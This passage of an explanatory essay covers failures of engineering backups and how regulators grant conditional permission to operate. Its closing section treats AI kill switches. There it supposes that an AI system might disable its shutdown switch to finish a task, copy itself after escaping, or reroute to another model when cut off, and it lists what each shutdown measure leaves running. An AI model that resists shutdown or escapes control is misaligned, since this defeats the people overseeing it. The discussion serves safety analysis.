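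People's behaviour can also make a backup less useful than its tests suggest. The FAA expected some pilots to crash while trying to save the aircraft instead of deploying the parachute, much as some military crews stay with their aircraft when they could eject. The parachute's tests covered only what happens after the pilot decides to pull the handle, so engineers have to include that decision when they estimate p.

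### The off-centre pipe in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig, killing 11 people. A *blowout preventer*, a stack of large valves around the drill pipe, stood on the seabed. As a last resort, a pair of blades in it called the blind shear ram was supposed to cut through the pipe and seal the well. If the rig lost power, hydraulic pressure and communication with the preventer, an automatic system was supposed to close the blades.

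Routine tests had shown that the preventer's parts moved and held pressure, but not that the ram could cut a pipe during a blowout. The National Academies, which reviewed the accident for the US government, found that nobody had designed or tested the preventer for the conditions that probably existed that night.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) concluded that the pipe in Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer had buckled and was off-centre when the blades closed. According to the CSB, the ram punctured the pipe instead of cutting and sealing it, and oil and gas poured out for 87 days. Dittrick (2011), in *DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP released*, reported that an earlier forensic examination by the company Det Norske Veritas also blamed an off-centre pipe. The investigators disagreed about why the pipe had buckled. The CSB attributed this to a large difference between the pressures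 inside and outside the pipe, and warned that the same thing could defeat blowout preventers on other wells.

The backup relied on the pipe being where the blades could cut it, but the pipe was not there. A severe blowout is likely to move the pipe, so the event that makes the backup necessary can also create conditions for which it was not verified. More routine tests of the same kind would not have revealed this problem.

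The ram's controls had ordinary faults as well. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill* lists two wiring errors and two backup battery failures. The preventer had two control units, and either could close the ram. According to the CSB's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report*, a wiring error drained a battery and disabled one unit. A wiring error in the other should have disabled it too, but a dead battery happened to cancel the effect, and the ram closed. Anyone who checked only whether the ram had moved would have concluded that its controls were in good order.

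The automatic system acted only after the explosion had severed the rig's connections to the preventer, so it could not have saved the people who died in the explosion. A clean cut at that point might still have prevented most of the oil spill.

### Two computers with the same program

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up less than a minute after launch on 4 June 1996. It carried two identical units that measured its motion, one active and one on standby. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the standby. Both units ran software developed for the smaller Ariane 4.

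About 30 seconds after lift-off, the software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The number was too big, so the standby unit shut down. The active unit did the same within 72 milliseconds, then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct an error in direction that didn't exist, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

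The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the conversion belonged to a function that had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had checked seven such conversions and protected four against overflow. They left the other three unprotected because they believed the values would stay within limits. This was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's planned trajectory. After the accident, a simulation with the real trajectory reproduced the failure.

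The board also criticised the decision to shut a unit down after any software error. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults. Shutting down is sensible for those, because a second unit is unlikely to have the same fault at the same time. But both units ran the same software, so the second was no help when the fault was in that software.

Britain's air traffic controllers lost a system in a similar way on 28 August 2023. The company NATS used a computer to extract the British part of each flight plan and pass it to controllers. A second computer was ready to take over. The two computers had separate power supplies and data feeds and were in different rooms, but they ran the same software.

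The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes how a single flight plan stopped both the primary computer and its backup. The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, included a waypoint in North Dakota called Devil's Lake, with the code DVL. A European system then added more waypoints, including Deauville in France, which has the same code. When the British software looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, it confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave long before entering. The primary computer stopped, as it was designed to do in such a case, so that controllers would never receive corrupt data. The secondary computer took over, received the same plan and stopped too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

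NATS staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with 800 in a typical busy hour. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The shutdown therefore worked as a safety measure, but the secondary computer failed to keep the service running.

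The fault was also hard to clear because the bad plan stayed at the front of the queue and stopped the computers again each time engineers reconnected them. More than four hours passed before NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, whose engineers estimate that they found the solution within half an hour.

The system had already processed more than 15 million plans without this failure. That record supports only the claim that fewer than one plan in five million causes such a failure. Over about five years in service, the system had handled about three million plans a year, so its record was consistent with one failure every 20 months.

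The review panel thought that the software should have set the bad plan aside and continued with the others. NATS replied that the software had no way to know whether one plan was faulty or many, so stopping was the safest choice. This is a reasonable argument for stopping the primary computer, but not for sending the same plan to the secondary. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have prevented this. Like NATS, it said that the secondary computer was mainly there for hardware faults. CAA's *Addendum* (2026) reported that by June 2026 all 34 of the review's recommendations were complete or part of continuing practice.

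### A robotaxi that pulled over with a person underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. After a collision, the car's software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over, based partly on which side of the car had been hit. Pulling over is often safer than stopping in a lane because it gets a damaged car out of traffic.

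The pedestrian was lying so low that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out to the side. The software classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from registering this. The car accelerated to 7.7 miles per hour. One rear wheel then spun at a different speed from the others, and another safety function classified this as a malfunction and stopped the car.

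Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the accident. The software worked as its designers intended, but they had assumed that it would be able to locate the struck person. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably also have hit the pedestrian. However, an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

Until then, Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that is right, the chance of even one such collision in five million miles was between 5% and 39%, so the record before the accident could have been clean even with the flaw. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that with the update, the car would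 have stayed where it was.

The formula for the residual failure rate assumes that a failed backup leaves people no worse off than having no backup. In this case, the pull-over added to the harm, and an emergency stop would have been better. A backup can also do harm when there is no emergency. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Cirrus Design Corporation Airplanes* (2023) responded to an accident and an incident with the SF50 jet. Part of its parachute system, an autopilot mode that prepares the aircraft for parachute deployment, had switched on by itself in flight. The FAA ordered operators to disable that mode.

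Engineers can include such harm in the formula by adding the rate at which the backup causes accidents. In the earlier example with 90% coverage, the backup reduced unprotected failures from 0.1 to 0.0101 a year. If it also caused an equally serious accident once every 11 years, that would cancel the benefit. This is a good reason for the F-16 designers' ranking and for counting unnecessary activations as carefully as the accidents the backup prevents.

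### Hundreds of cars asking for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo driverless cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But when the software has low confidence in its plan, it can send a remote worker a request to confirm it, and the car waits for the answer. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

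A calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once an hour, with requests spread evenly, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Nine workers are then enough. If 300 cars need help in the same minute, nine workers can answer only 18 requests a minute, and the last car waits about 17 minutes. Each answer may still be correct and take 30 seconds, as in a test with one car.

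The assumption that cars would need help at different times failed because the blackout created requests across the whole fleet at once, and every car shared the same limited backup. Stopping was also a poor safe state, because many stopped cars in a blackout can delay fire engines and ambulances, even though one car waiting at a quiet junction does little harm. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should reduce requests, but it also means relying more on the software's judgement. This is the company's account of its own failure, and outsiders would need the waiting times for individual requests to check it.

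### Sorting the cases

Most of these failures involved more than one of the three ways to be left unprotected.

| Case | Demand outside the verified set | Backup failed on a demand it should have handled | Action came too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR20, Deltona 2009 | Too little height | – | Parachute came out just above the trees |
| SR22, Dallas 2013 | – | Parachute stayed in its compartment | – |
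| *Deepwater Horizon* | Buckled, off-centre pipe | Wiring errors and dead batteries | Ram closed after the explosion |
| Ariane 501 | Software error on a new trajectory | – | – |
| NATS 2023 | Software error in both computers | – | Repair took hours |
| Cruise 2023 | Person low on the ground in front of the car | – | – |
| Waymo 2025 | Power cut across the city | – | Answers came after long waits |

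The column for demands outside the verified set has the most entries, but most backup failures may not be of this kind. Surprising and expensive accidents get long public reports, while a flat battery usually gets none. The cases here were also chosen from those reports because they show how assumptions fail. They are good evidence that each assumption *can* fail, but they can't show how often.

Commissioned reports also have gaps. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version of its analysis blacks out much of the technical detail. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated how Cruise had informed regulators, was working for both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors' own. The firm found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging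 before the company met officials the next day, but Cruise did not point it out in its first meetings with regulators. Its staff had planned to show a video rather than describe the dragging, and connection problems interrupted the video in several meetings. An official record based on those meetings alone might have stated only that the car hit a pedestrian and stopped.

Testing two waypoints with the same code seems obvious in hindsight, but before the NATS failure this was one of countless possible combinations. The panel found that several conditions had to coincide, and both NATS and its supplier said that safety checks could not reasonably have found this particular flight.

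Engineers could have found the NATS and Ariane problems before the failures, using information they already had. NATS had identified duplicate waypoints as a problem and required the software to handle them. The programmers missed part of the logic because the code was more complicated than expected, and later testing didn't catch the omission. Ariane's engineers had the planned trajectory and could have run the simulation before the launch. The buckling at Macondo is different because, according to the CSB, the industry had not recognised that mechanism. A test with an off-centre pipe could still have shown that the ram might fail, even if nobody knew how a pipe would move off-centre.

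## How partial evidence becomes permission to operate

Even a careful search leaves gaps in what engineers know about a backup, so regulators must decide on incomplete evidence whether a plant may run or an aircraft may fly. They seldom simply approve or refuse. They may credit the backup with only modest reliability, ask for another that works differently, limit how long a failure can go undetected, or restrict operation. In Britain, they also consider whether closing the gaps would cost far more than it is worth.

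### Limited credit at Sizewell B

Sizewell B has two protection systems, and the primary one runs on computers. A minister explains in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, that the primary system would protect against all faults, while a secondary system without computers would protect against "the less unlikely faults". The secondary system was therefore not meant to cover the rarest faults, and the reactor depends on the software for those.

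*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, gives the reliability each system needed. The software system could fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The simpler, hard-wired system that backs it up had to be ten times more reliable, failing on no more than one demand in 10,000.

To illustrate this division with invented frequencies, suppose one fault happens once a year and another once in 10,000 years. If the two systems fail independently, both miss the common fault with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or about once in ten million years. The software alone misses the rare fault at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ a year, which is also once in ten million years. The figure for the common fault is probably too optimistic, because the systems may share causes of failure. Shared causes also limited the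 claims for each system separately. Daly and Orme (1992) report in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* that the limit came from the common-cause failure rates analysts assigned, not from random hardware failures.

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), then Britain's nuclear regulator, had limited how reliable developers could claim their software was. In 1991 it judged that safety software could achieve a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands if the developers met every part of a demanding "special case procedure". It did not think anyone could demonstrate a rate of one in 100,000 with the techniques of the time. Sizewell B's claim of one in 1,000 was well within the limit, which left some margin if the developers fell short of the procedure.

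The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software met this more modest figure. They relied on the quality of the development process, analysis of the finished program and testing. Other experts wanted a statistical test with representative simulated demands. To support the claim with 99% confidence, the software would have had to handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. At five minutes each, that would take 16 days on one test rig, although preparing realistic demands would take longer. These experts wanted more confidence in the same reliability figure, not a higher figure. Littlewood and colleagues write that there seemed to be no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

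British regulators have kept asking for simple backups. The designers of the UK EPR, a French-designed reactor, added a non-computerised safety system. Before safety-related construction could start, ONR (the Office for Nuclear Regulation, NII's successor) still required them to show that this system was different enough from the computer-based ones and to justify the reliability claimed for the combination. The Rolls-Royce small modular reactor design that ONR reviewed puts a hard-wired system in the highest safety class and the main reactor protection system one class below. ONR saw strong potential in this arrangement, but warned that a target of one failure in 1,000 demands would require more evidence than the lower class normally does.

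Limiting the credit works because permission to operate no longer depends on a number that nobody can demonstrate. But it makes the simple backup more important, and that backup must actually be simple. Littlewood and colleagues argue that only extreme simplicity can justify confidence that a system is free of certain design faults, which is also the idea behind the probability of perfection. For two software systems, they suggest assuming that diversity makes the pair only about ten times more reliable than one alone.

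### When a digital system needs a different backup

American regulators have long worried that a single design fault could disable every copy of a digital protection system. The NRC's 1993 policy required applicants to assess whether their plants had enough diversity to cope with such a fault. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*, Dorman (2022) asked the NRC's commissioners to accept risk-based arguments as well, including arguments for having no diverse automatic backup at all. The NRC staff proposed this as a second path alongside the existing one.

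The commissioners approved the change, with edits, in May 2023. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, sets out the revised policy in four points:

1. The applicant must assess the plant's defences against common-cause failures of the digital system, in as much depth as the system's importance to risk warrants.
2. For each postulated failure, the applicant must use realistic ("best-estimate") methods, a risk-based approach, or both.
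3. The applicant must show that the failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is not significant for risk. If it *is* significant and no other measure is demonstrably adequate, the plant must have a diverse backup.
4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system, although the applicant may propose another approach if the plant's design is comparably safe.

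The backup in point 3 can perform a different function from the system it replaces, as long as that function also keeps the reactor safe. An operator can start it by hand if there is enough time. It can also be equipment without the formal "safety-related" status that nuclear rules give to the most important systems, provided its quality is sufficient.

An invented example shows what "significant for risk" can mean. Suppose a common design fault would disable the digital system on one demand in 10,000. An accident that happens once in 10,000 years would then coincide with that failure once in 100 million years. NRC guidance generally treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year as very small, so a diverse backup for this accident would barely reduce the risk. A disturbance that happens once a year would coincide with the failure once in 10,000 years.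 If that led to core damage, a diverse backup would reduce the risk a great deal.

The argument depends heavily on the figure of one in 10,000, and such figures are hard to establish for software. The risk-based path is therefore safest when the accident is so rare that the conclusion would hold even if the figure were much worse. It is riskier when an applicant needs a very low software failure probability to avoid installing a backup.

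NRC reviewers apply the policy through guidance called Branch Technical Position 7-19. Some commenters wanted the NRC to limit the guidance to safety-related equipment and complained that its method for judging a system's importance was confusing. The staff agreed that the guidance used terms inconsistently but refused to limit its scope.

### A limit on hidden failures

An airliner may fly for months with a *latent* failure, such as a broken backup that nobody has noticed. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for newly certified airliners, limits the risk from certain combinations of a latent failure and an *active* failure, which the crew would notice.

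The limit applies when two failures together would be catastrophic and either of them could stay hidden, or latent, for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further fault tolerance is impractical and that, once any single latent failure has happened, a catastrophe from the remaining active failures would still be "remote". The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure must also add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

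These conditions add to an older requirement that any catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance treats as about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Suppose a primary system fails once in 100 million flight hours and its backup has an undetected failure 10% of the time. The combined rate is 10⁻⁸ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which meets the older requirement. But one aircraft in ten would be flying without a working backup, which exceeds the 1-in-1,000 limit.

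The other condition prevents the opposite imbalance. If the backup is broken only one millionth of the time but the primary fails once in 1,000 flight hours, the combined rate is again 10⁻⁹. But an aircraft with a broken backup would have a catastrophic failure once in 1,000 hours, far more often than the "remote" limit of roughly 10⁻⁵ per hour. A design that only just met both limits would still fail the overall target, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ is 10⁻⁸.

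Manufacturers can meet the limit by requiring inspections. If the hidden failure happens once per million flight hours, its probability reaches 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 hours, so mechanics have to check the part at least that often. If two such hidden failures could combine with the same active failure, mechanics have to check each part at least every 500 hours. The FAA makes these inspections mandatory. The calculation assumes that the inspection finds every failure, so if a check has low proof-test coverage, the real probability would be higher than calculated.

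The FAA originally proposed a broader limit of 1 in 1,000 for each significant latent failure, which manufacturers could avoid only by showing that meeting it was impractical. Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, objected that the limit would apply even if three or four other failures had to happen before anyone was in danger. The final rule requires manufacturers to eliminate such failures where practical, or otherwise minimise the time they stay hidden. Manufacturers don't have to do either if the system would still meet its safety targets assuming that the latent failure had already happened. This assumption is conservative, like setting q = 1 for untested demands.

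### Operating with a degraded backup

A backup that met every requirement when it was approved will sometimes break. American nuclear plants may keep running for a limited period, called the *allowed outage time*, while they repair it. The NRC's standard specifications generally give a plant 72 hours to repair one of its two emergency diesel generators before it must shut down. Within 24 hours, the operator must also either rule out the same fault in the other generator or start that generator to check that it works.

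If the grid fails once in 30 years and the remaining generator fails on one demand in 50, the chance of losing all power over three days is about 5 in a million. If the fault that stopped one generator also has a 50% chance of stopping the other, the chance rises to about 140 in a million. That is more than the risk of running for two months with a remaining generator that doesn't have the fault, which is why the check for a common cause comes so early.

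In December 2016, a backup generator at Unit 3 of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona failed badly during a test. The plant was allowed to run for ten days with a generator out of service. The NRC extended this limit first to 21 days and then to 62, while the plant kept other power sources available to compensate. By the figures above, 62 days would add a risk of about 110 in a million. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on how reliable the extra sources are and how thoroughly engineers have ruled out a shared fault.

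Airlines use a *minimum equipment list*, which states what may be broken at take-off, for how long and under what conditions. Repairs are typically due within three, ten or 120 days, depending on the item. Many twin-engine airliners, for example, may depart with one engine-driven generator broken if a working generator on the auxiliary power unit replaces it. The FAA allows these lists to include a failure that affects the strength of the structure, or the systems that protect it, only if the aircraft keeps the required safety margins for that failure and for any later one. The manufacturer can count flight restrictions when calculating those margins.

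It is often unclear whether a backup still works. Suppose a valve in an emergency cooling system should open within 10 seconds, but takes 12 in a test. The plant's engineers then make an *operability determination*, a judgement about whether the system can still do its job. If the accident analysis shows that water is needed only after 20 seconds, and the valve is not getting slower, they may conclude that the system can. Under the NRC's inspection guidance, they need a reasonable expectation that the system will work, but they don't have to be certain.

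However, the engineers cannot argue that the valve is acceptable because an accident is unlikely, since the guidance requires them to assume that the accident happens. An allowed outage time is based on the low chance that the backup will be needed during a short outage, while an operability determination concerns only whether the backup would work.

The operator can support the determination with compensating measures, such as testing the slow valve every week or stationing a person beside it in case it sticks. But a person needs time to notice the problem, reach the valve and open it, perhaps in heat or steam. If water must flow within 20 seconds, a measure that seems adequate on paper might still be too slow.

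### Halving exposure to offset a gap

Restrictions can also offset a known gap in coverage. Suppose a driverless shuttle bus needs its emergency brakes once every ten years. The brakes fail on one demand in 1,000 on dry or wet roads and, pessimistically, on every demand on ice. The operator expects 0.5% of demands to occur on ice. The residual failure rate is then 0.1 × (0.995 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 1), or about 0.0006 unprotected failures a year, which the regulator accepts as the limit.

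New road measurements show that the true share is 1%. The rate is now 0.0011, nearly double the limit. The operator can't verify the brakes on ice before spring, so it considers several restrictions.

| Restriction | Demands a year on dry or wet roads | Demands a year on ice | Unprotected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Half the hours, cut evenly | 0.0495 | 0.0005 | 0.00055 |
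| Half the hours, cut only on ice-free days | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.00105 |
| No service when forecasters expect ice | 0.097 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

Halving operating hours evenly across icy and ice-free days brings the annual rate back under the limit, but only because it halves the number of times the backup is needed on ice. If the operator cuts the same number of hours from ice-free days alone, the rate hardly changes. Banning operation when forecasters expect ice works much better, assuming they predict 90% of icy hours, and might remove only a few days of service.

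The ban also depends less on the estimate. If 2% of demands really happen on ice, halving the hours gives 0.00105, well above the limit, while the ban gives 0.0003. Halving the hours halves the number of accidents only by carrying fewer people. Each trip is no safer, and some of the people no longer carried may travel in a more dangerous way instead.

### How much safety is worth paying for

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express this as a duty to keep risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). Littlewood and colleagues describe three bands of risk. Above an upper level, a plant may not operate except in extraordinary circumstances. Below a much lower level, the risk is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions are impracticable or, near the top of the band,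 their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose better brakes for the shuttle would work on ice and cost £50,000. Without the ban, they would prevent about 0.001 accidents a year, or 0.01 over ten years. If each accident kills one person on average, and preventing a death is worth about £2 million, the benefit is £20,000. The brakes cost 2.5 times as much, but the operator might well have to buy them anyway. British guidance has considered factors of up to about ten for high risks, so the cost may not be grossly disproportionate.

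With the ban in place, the brakes would prevent only a tenth as many accidents. Their benefit falls to £2,000, and the cost is now 25 times that. So a cheap temporary restriction can remove the argument for a permanent repair, even though the restriction works only if staff follow it every winter.

For software, the main difficulty is that an operator can often estimate the cost of more testing or a formal proof, but usually not how much either would improve reliability. Littlewood and colleagues also distinguish between making a system safer and demonstrating that it is safe. ALARP applies to making it safer, while regulators and operators can negotiate how much demonstration is enough. This helps explain why the dispute over statistical tests at Sizewell B had no obvious answer.

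They also noticed that operators adopt cheap safety features with little debate but argue at length against expensive ones. Operators can negotiate only the margin above the minimum standard, and that margin protects people when an estimate is wrong.

### Writing down the doubts

A safety case brings all these arguments together, but a long argument can look convincing and still contain a serious mistake. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had left many hazards unresolved.

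One remedy is to state every assumption explicitly. In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby suggests writing parts of the argument as theorems of the form "if these assumptions hold, this system satisfies this claim". Proof-checking software rejects such a theorem if it depends on an unstated assumption. Engineers can then look for evidence for each assumption and monitor some of them while the system is running.

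Robin Bloomfield and Rushby later developed a stricter method called *Assurance 2.0*. Whoever writes the case breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Ideally, the smaller claims together guarantee the main one, so any gap in the reasoning has to be stated as a separate claim. The writer also looks for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. Each defeater stays in the case, either with an answer or as a doubt that somebody has explicitly accepted.

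For the shuttle, part of such a case might look like this.

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle has fewer than 0.0006 unprotected failures a year on this route |
| Evidence | Braking tests on dry and wet roads, and three winters of road temperatures |
| Assumption | Staff cancel the service whenever forecasters expect ice |
| Defeater | A shaded bridge can freeze when forecasters don't expect ice |
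| Answer | A temperature sensor on the bridge also stops the service |
| Remaining doubt | Spilled oil could make the road as slippery as ice, and nobody knows how often this happens |

Assurance 2.0 also addresses how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose the shuttle would pass a braking test on a dry track 99% of the time, whether or not its brakes work on ice. Passing that test gives engineers no evidence about braking on ice, however often they repeat it. If the shuttle would pass a test on an ice rink 95% of the time with brakes that work on ice and 5% of the time with brakes that don't, a single pass is 19 times as likely if the brakes work on ice.

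The method is meant to continue until no credible new information would change the decision. That standard is demanding, and it still relies on people to think of the defeaters. Someone writing a safety case for the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout preventer could hardly have predicted the buckled pipe, but listing "the pipe is in the centre" as an assumption would have given a reviewer something to question. Some AI developers now write safety cases too.

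### Objections to conditional permission

The reliability figures behind these permissions may have little basis. A research report for ONR found a lack of guidance on how to produce realistic figures for software in risk models. Without them, software failures can artificially dominate the results. ONR sensibly tells its inspectors that a reliability claim should reflect how new the equipment is, how much relevant experience there is, and how uncertain the conditions are, but this advice doesn't give them a way to calculate a figure.

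The best reply is to check whether the decision would still hold if the number were much worse. The ban on running in icy weather would still hold, but the decision to halve the shuttle's hours would not. Littlewood and colleagues note that a plant's overall risk often hardly changes with the reliability of one component, because other safeguards also protect the plant. An operator who can show this does not need an exact figure. An unsupported figure should not decide the matter if a small change in it would reverse the decision.

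Temporary permissions also tend to last. The joints in the Space Shuttle's boosters had two rubber rings, with the second as a backup to the first. In 1982, NASA stopped counting on the second ring because it might not seal once pressure had distorted the joint. It then waived the requirement for a backup and kept flying. In 1985, after engineers found that hot gas had burned through a first ring, NASA put a formal constraint on launches but waived it for every flight up to the last launch of *Challenger*.

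ONR (2025) judged Sizewell B's third periodic safety review inadequate in three areas and found that some shortfalls from the second were still partly or fully unresolved. It identified 16 matters that required more work. These findings show that known shortfalls can stay open from one review to the next even under close supervision, but they are not evidence that the reactor's protection systems were unsafe.

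Deadlines help if missing one stops operation automatically, as with a minimum equipment list, but they help less if the operator can easily get an extension. A regulator can also count the total time under temporary permissions, since ten one-week extensions expose people to the risk for as long as one ten-week extension. Sometimes a repair is hard to approve. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Canada's Darlington nuclear plant could not change its protection software after commissioning, because nobody could feasibly show that a change would preserve its reliability.

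Researchers have also looked for real cases of *risk compensation*, the effect in the earlier example of pilots who fly in worse weather because they have a parachute. Aschenbrenner and Biehl found that Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, apparently because drivers with the brakes drove more aggressively. But Cohen and Einav (2003) found that American seat-belt laws saved lives, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers drove less carefully.

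Risk compensation is most worrying when the organisation that benefits from the extra risk also decides how much to take. The shuttle's operator might use its new bridge sensor to justify running on nights when it would previously have cancelled the service. A regulator can prevent much of this by limiting exposure as a condition of the permission, as the AEC did when it limited reactor power while emergency cooling remained unproven.

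### The case for refusing

Refusing to operate makes most sense when a system is likely to face conditions its backup hasn't been verified for, the harm would be severe, and no operating restriction would avoid those conditions. On the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters pointed out that the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Forecasters expected temperatures around freezing. The engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, but managers overruled them. Some of the engineers later said they had felt pressure to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe.

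When regulators refuse permission, they put the burden of proof back on the operator, who usually has the best access to the evidence and the most to gain from approval. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister's assurance that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate would not consent to using the protection software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. This gave the operator a strong reason to pay for the analysis. Regulators lose much of that leverage if they grant permission before the evidence exists.

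Refusing permission also has drawbacks. A hospital with a partly verified generator is safer than one with no generator, and closing a power station may mean burning more coal or risking blackouts. How serious these drawbacks are depends on when the problem is found. ONR could raise its doubts about the UK EPR's backup before construction, when the designers could still change it on paper. By the time the AEC learned of the emergency-cooling problem, 11 plants were operating, and refusing permission would have meant shutting them down.

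## What theory shows about shutting down an AI system

People use "kill switch" for almost any means of stopping or limiting an AI system. The AI system is the primary system, and the switch is its backup. Unlike the primary systems in most of the earlier examples, an AI system may be able to plan. It might work out that a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task, and disable the switch. The same failure would then create the demand for the backup and defeat it, so p could be high even if the switch had worked in every test.

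### What counts as a backup

An operator can try to stop an AI system in several ways, and each leaves something running or undone.

| Backup | What it does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor | Blocks or flags suspicious actions | Harmful actions it doesn't recognise |
| Human review | Lets a person refuse an action in advance | Actions that need no approval, and the reviewer's mistakes |
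| Transfer to a more limited model | Gives the task to a weaker model that people trust more | The first model's faulty or unfinished work |
| Revoked permissions | Cancels passwords and access keys | Anything the system can do without them |
| Halted process | Stops the program | Other copies, and instructions already sent |
| Disconnected network or power | Isolates or turns off the machines | Copies on other machines |

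*AI Kill Switches* (2026), an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts shutdown measures by level, from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organisations with technical control over the switch. An intervention owner may not be the model's developer. For example, a developer might be able to cancel a customer's access, while a cloud company controls the power to the servers.

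Measures at each level can also be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broad measures disrupt more unrelated services, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, with more coordination between the owners of the systems involved.

Before ordering a shutdown, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. Finding this out takes time. Suppose an escaped agent copies itself every ten minutes, and every copy does the same. If officials need an hour to find the right company and reach someone there, they will face 64 agents instead of one.

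Experts disagree less than headlines suggest about whether an AI kill switch is possible, because much depends on scale. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Scientific American that a local cut-off is "technically trivial" but a global one is almost impossible (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, 2026). *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (The Indian Express, 2026) points out that even for a local shutdown, cutting the grid connection may not be enough, because data centres have robust backup systems to save their work in an outage.

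Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a "keep-alive" message every minute and stop if none arrived. This resembles the shutdown valve that a spring closes when air pressure fails. The chip could run for up to a minute after the last message, and an agent that takes ten actions a second could take 600 in that time. A fault in the messaging system would also stop chips that were working properly.

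Stopping one model may not stop the agent that uses it. An agent combines a model with a *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* (2026) that a harness can be 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model when it loses access to the first. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work. That is true if the shutdown must be guaranteed to stop every possible agent, but a harness still needs a computer, a model and usually a paid account, and an operator can cut off any of these once it has found them.

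### Stopping in the middle of a task

A parked car is usually in a safe state, but the safe state for an AI agent depends on what it was doing. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 patient records to a clinic's new database and deleting each original once it has checked the copy. A monitor halts it after 6,000. The agent can do no further harm, but the appointment system still reads the old database and can't find most of the patients. Letting the agent finish would solve this, but it would mean trusting an agent that the monitor has just flagged.

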